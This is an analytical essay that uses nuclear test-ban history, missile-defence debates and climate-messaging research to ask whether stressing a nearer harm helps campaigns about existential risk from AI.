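SANE and similar groups wanted governments to stop all tests, because new weapons are hard to develop without testing. The American, British and Soviet governments suspended testing in late 1958 while they negotiated a permanent ban, but they couldn't agree on inspections. An underground test can look like a small earthquake on a seismograph, so American officials wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites. They asked for about 20 visits a year and later considered as few as five, while the Soviets usually offered no more than three.

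A ban that left out underground tests would avoid this dispute and still prevent most of the fallout. John McCone, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, which made America's nuclear weapons, pressed for one in January 1959. He had opposed a test halt only months earlier, so he had good reason to prefer a remedy for fallout that let weapons development continue. President Eisenhower offered the Soviets a similar ban that April, but they insisted on a full ban.

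Testing resumed in 1961. By 1963 the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both sides, and President Kennedy hoped that a treaty would isolate China, which was close to building a bomb. Once negotiators gave up on banning underground tests, they reached agreement in only 12 days, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The Partial Test Ban Treaty prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

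The Joint Chiefs of Staff, America's most senior military officers, had insisted that a limited test ban must not significantly weaken the United States relative to the Soviet Union, according to the US State Department's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16*. They accepted the treaty on conditions that included further testing, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

The historian Lawrence Wittner gives public pressure much of the credit for the Partial Test Ban Treaty. In Peace and Health Blog's *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a nuclear weapons-free world* (2023), he quotes Eisenhower telling weapons scientists that the country could not let itself be "crucified on a cross of atoms." Kennedy also stressed the nearer harm when he announced the agreement on television, speaking of children with leukaemia and bone cancer. Protest over fallout probably explains why governments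 wanted to end open-air tests, but the missile crisis and China better explain why they reached agreement in 1963.

Fallout therefore reached the highest grade of policy acceptance, a binding rule. But the treaty did not limit how many nuclear weapons a country could have or when it could use them.

### More tests and more warheads

The treaty worked well against fallout because the three governments stopped testing in the atmosphere, although France and China refused to sign and kept testing there for years. A study completed in 2001 tentatively estimated that fallout from 1950s tests may have caused more than 11,000 deaths in the United States alone. The treaty was therefore worth having even though it did nothing about nuclear war.

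Weapons development continued underground. The table uses yearly test counts from the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, American stockpile figures from the US Department of Energy, and polls that Boyer cites. The world warhead totals come from CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009* and from Kristensen, Korda and colleagues' *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (2025).

| Measure | Up to the treaty | Afterwards |
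|---|---|---|
| American nuclear tests | 151 in 1954–58; 153 in 1959–63 | 229 in 1964–68 |
| Nuclear tests worldwide | 600 by the end of 1963 | 1,456 since then |
| American warheads | 28,133 in 1963 | 31,255 in 1967, the peak |
| Warheads worldwide | 33,977 in 1963 | About 70,300 in 1986, the peak |
| Americans naming war as the most urgent problem | 64% in 1959 | 16% in 1965 |

The United States tested more often after the treaty than before it, even compared with the five years before the 1958 moratorium. Boyer quotes the physicist Bernard Feld, who called the treaty an "ecological blessing" but "an arms-control disaster."

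The second half of that verdict is harsh, because the treaty did not cause the arms race. The American arsenal had already grown about twentyfold in the ten years before 1963, and grew only another 11 percent before it began to shrink. Most of the later increase in the world total was Soviet. Without the treaty, both countries would probably have built the same weapons and tested more of them in the open air.

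### Why the movement shrank

The Student Peace Union, whose conventions had once attracted hundreds of delegates, drew 25 in the spring of 1964 and disbanded. Magazines published far fewer articles about nuclear weapons, and within a few years nuclear war had vanished from the list of problems that Americans named as most urgent. Boyer gives five reasons:

- Treaties and better relations with the Soviet Union made war seem less likely.
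- Underground tests were out of sight, and memories of Hiroshima were fading.
- Officials promoted nuclear power as a source of cheap energy, which gave the atom a better image.
- Nuclear strategy became a subject for experts, who offered the reassuring theory that the weapons existed only to deter an attack.
- The Vietnam War and the student radicalism of the 1960s took up activists' energy.

The test ban contributed to the sense of safety and put the tests out of sight, but it had little to do with the other three. Vietnam is the strongest rival explanation. In a 1969 Gallup poll that let people name two or three important problems, 63 percent mentioned Vietnam and 2 percent mentioned the danger of nuclear war. At a SANE board meeting in 1966, disarmament was item nine on an agenda otherwise devoted mainly to Vietnam, and in 1969 the group dropped "Nuclear" from its name. So a present harm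 did displace an existential one, but nuclear weapons had not caused the Vietnam War. A closer comparison for AI would be a recession that pushed AI off the agenda, rather than a harm involving AI itself, such as a scandal over chatbots.

The timing suggests that both Vietnam and the treaty contributed to the decline. The Student Peace Union collapsed almost a year before America's major escalation in Vietnam, so the war can't be the only cause. But *The Nuclear Threat Ignored* (2013), Wittner's chapter on the decline, reports that about 200,000 people joined antinuclear marches in 13 countries in the spring of 1962, and half a million in 20 countries by 1964. If people had cared only about fallout, the marches should not have grown after the treaty.

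An earlier pause in testing also counts against a simple explanation. SANE filled much of Madison Square Garden in May 1960, when the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain had not tested a weapon for about 18 months. But that pause was temporary, and campaigners still wanted a treaty. After they got one in 1963, many concluded that the nuclear crisis was over, as Wittner explains in Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*. Others were exhausted after a decade of protest.

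### Whether the treaty led to others

Wittner accepts that pressure to halt testing fell once fallout was no longer a major concern, but he still considers the treaty a turning point. He thinks it reduced hostility between the superpowers and showed that they could agree to control nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968, and the first agreements from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in 1972. Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today.

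The treaty plausibly helped, because governments that have kept one agreement have more reason to trust each other with a second. But the missile crisis had also given both superpowers a reason to seek agreements, and they might have signed the later ones without the test ban. The most direct continuation of the treaty, a ban on all tests, took until 1996 to negotiate and still has not entered into force.

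The movement came back in the late 1970s, when a new arms race and careless talk of nuclear war alarmed people. In polls, up to 80 percent of Americans supported its campaign to freeze the superpowers' arsenals, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. The Wilson Center's account of a talk by Wittner says that such opposition helped persuade President Reagan to favour eliminating all American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles, which the two countries agreed to do in 1987.

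The freeze campaign could not point to fallout from open-air American or Soviet tests, so it is evidence that a movement can grow by talking about the larger danger directly. A nearer harm may still have helped, since the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station had revived fears of radiation. The number of warheads has since fallen to about 12,187, but Kristensen and colleagues stress that most of the reduction came in the 1990s. The Cold War was over by then, so neither wave of protest can explain the whole reduction.

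### The experts who opposed missile defence

Stix and Maas consider the best nuclear precedent to be the campaign against anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which shoot down incoming missiles. Scientists argued that these systems would speed up the arms race, because the United States and the Soviet Union would each build more missiles to overwhelm the other's defences. The scientists won over important American officials and prepared the way for the 1972 ABM Treaty, which limited each country to two systems. Stix and Maas attribute this success to the scientists' close agreement on concrete policy goals, the ethical case they made in public, and their good contacts among policymakers and Soviet scientists.

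The experts mostly succeeded without a mass movement. Boyer says that strategists, columnists and arms-control specialists conducted most of the debate, and one scientist remarked in 1967 on how little the public seemed to care.

When the army chose ABM sites near large cities, residents around Chicago, Boston and Seattle objected to a nearer harm, that of having nuclear-armed interceptors close to their homes. Their protests helped turn a specialist question into a national one. In March 1969 President Nixon gave the residents what they wanted by moving the planned system to missile bases in thinly populated areas. The system still went ahead, and that August the Senate narrowly approved construction in North Dakota.

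The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. But a companion agreement limited missile launchers, not the number of warheads on each missile, and the United States was developing missiles that could carry up to 16 warheads. Agreement on one goal was enough to achieve it, but the arms race continued.

Like Asilomar, the missile defence case is an imperfect precedent for an alliance between AI ethics and AI safety, because although the experts came from different disciplines, they all worried about nuclear war.

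### The finite pool of worry

A campaign that stresses a nearer harm could backfire if people have a finite pool of worry. The psychologist Elke Weber proposed this idea in the 1990s to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. Weber and another psychologist, Lorraine Whitmarsh, later reported that the 2008 recession had displaced some concern about climate change. Whitmarsh's evidence was people's doubts about whether climate change was real or serious.

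COVID-19 was a much harder test, because it threatened people's health and income at the same time. One of the best studies of its effects is *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change* (Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2021), which surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, three months into Britain's restrictions.

Evensen and colleagues found that concern about climate change barely changed. Three of four measures of how serious people thought it was showed no significant difference. The average for the fourth, its seriousness for "you and your family", fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. People had also become slightly more convinced that climate change was real. When asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55 percent chose climate change and 33 percent chose COVID-19. For Britain's future, 42 percent chose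 climate change and 43 percent chose COVID-19.

Attention to climate change, unlike worry about it, did fall. Evensen and colleagues also examined about 124 million British tweets and found that the share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145 percent in the year before the pandemic to 0.064 percent between March and August 2020. *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), a study in which Weber herself took part, found the same pattern. As people paid more attention to COVID-19 and worried more about it, they paid less attention to climate change and terrorism but did not worry less about either.

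These results are evidence against the idea that people have a fixed supply of worry, but they are not decisive. Youth climate strikes and Australian wildfires also took place between the two British surveys and might have raised concern about climate change enough to hide a fall. Evensen and colleagues suggest that climate change may have become a permanent worry for many people since 2008. Existential risk from AI is much newer to the public, so concern about it may be less settled and easier to displace.

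The fall in attention matters more to a campaigner who needs officials' time. But the pandemic was a separate crisis from climate change, whereas a scandal about AI could draw attention to AI as a whole. None of these studies tested whether stressing one harm from climate change made people worry less about another.

### Climate policy as health policy

Baum borrowed the idea of co-benefits for AI from climate policy, where researchers have tested more directly whether co-benefits make people more willing to support action. In *Co-benefits of addressing climate change can motivate action around the world* (2016), Bain, Milfont and colleagues surveyed 6,196 people in 24 countries. Those who expected climate action to bring economic and scientific progress, or a more caring society, were more willing to act, even if they doubted that climate change was real. Expecting less pollution and disease,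 the co-benefits most like a remedy for a present harm, was less strongly linked to willingness to act. Because this was a survey, it couldn't show that hearing about a benefit changes anyone's mind.

Experiments have given mixed results. Bernauer and McGrath (2016) gave 1,675 people different reasons for cutting emissions, including better health, new jobs and stronger communities. They concluded that simple reframing was unlikely to increase public support for climate policy, and that campaigners might as well keep talking about the risks of climate change.

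Stokes and Warshaw (2017) had more success in *Renewable energy policy design and framing influence public support in the United States*. They described a bill requiring electricity companies to use more renewable energy, and varied its stated effects. People supported the bill more when told it would reduce air pollution or create jobs, and less when told it would raise their electricity bills. This may have worked better because people learned what a particular bill would do for them, rather than just hearing a new argument for climate policy in general.

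A larger experiment by Dasandi, Graham and colleagues (2022), with 7,500 people in five countries, also found that messages about health or the environment raised support. These studies used different policies, messages and countries, so none strictly replicates another. Together, they suggest that health messages can raise support, but not reliably.

As with the messages about AI, support for a policy doesn't show that people accept the larger danger, since someone whose child has asthma may want a coal plant closed for that reason alone.

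The experiments also don't show that greater support led to stronger policy, because they measured what people told a researcher, not what legislators did. The American record gives little reason to think it would. The Obama administration promoted its Clean Power Plan partly on health grounds, estimating that by 2030 it would prevent up to 3,600 premature deaths a year. The Supreme Court suspended the plan in 2016 before it took effect, and the Trump administration repealed it in 2019.

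China is a better example of air quality concerns leading to action. After severe smog in early 2013, the government ordered some of the most polluted regions to burn less coal, and national coal use fell for the next three years. But a slowdown in heavy industry contributed to the fall, and coal use later rose to new records.

### Whether one remedy serves both

The history of fallout and air pollution suggests that stressing a nearer harm helps a campaign against a larger danger when the same remedy reduces both. If governments can fix the nearer harm separately, the campaign may lose its best argument while the larger danger remains.

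Closing a coal plant prevents both air pollution and carbon dioxide emissions, but fitting it with a scrubber, which removes sulphur dioxide from the exhaust, reduces only the pollution. American power stations cut their sulphur dioxide emissions by about a third between 1990 and 2005, largely because of a law against acid rain, while their carbon dioxide emissions rose by nearly a third. Sulphur pollution also forms particles that reflect sunlight, so removing it without cutting carbon dioxide makes the planet slightly warmer.

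Campaigners asked for a ban on all nuclear tests, which would have reduced both dangers. Instead, the tests were moved underground, which prevented only the fallout.

So campaigners can't rely on choosing a harm that has a shared remedy, because their opponents may offer a separate remedy for that harm alone. McCone did this with fallout, and the White House did something similar in 2026 when it offered to protect children while overriding state rules on AI development. A filter that stops a chatbot from discussing suicide with teenagers is a separate remedy. A regulator that can test any advanced model and keep it off the market is closer to a shared one, if its powers also cover models that companies use only internally.

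The distinction fits the remedies better than the movements. Climate campaigners kept campaigning after the acid rain law passed, perhaps because fossil fuels cause so many other harms that no single remedy could end them all. The movement against nuclear weapons is the only one here that shrank after the nearer harm got its own remedy, and it also had to compete with the Vietnam War for attention.

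Two cases are too few to establish a rule, especially one drawn from those same cases. Nuclear weapons and climate change are famous partly because their campaigns grew large, and people who write about AI tend to pick precedents that support their advice. Stix and Maas, for example, chose their historical cases to illustrate the value of cooperation. Campaigns that stressed a nearer harm and failed are much harder to find. A fairer test would start with a list of campaigns compiled by someone who didn't know how they ended. One group of researchers would judge whether each nearer harm had a separate remedy, and another would record what governments did about the larger danger over the next ten or twenty years.
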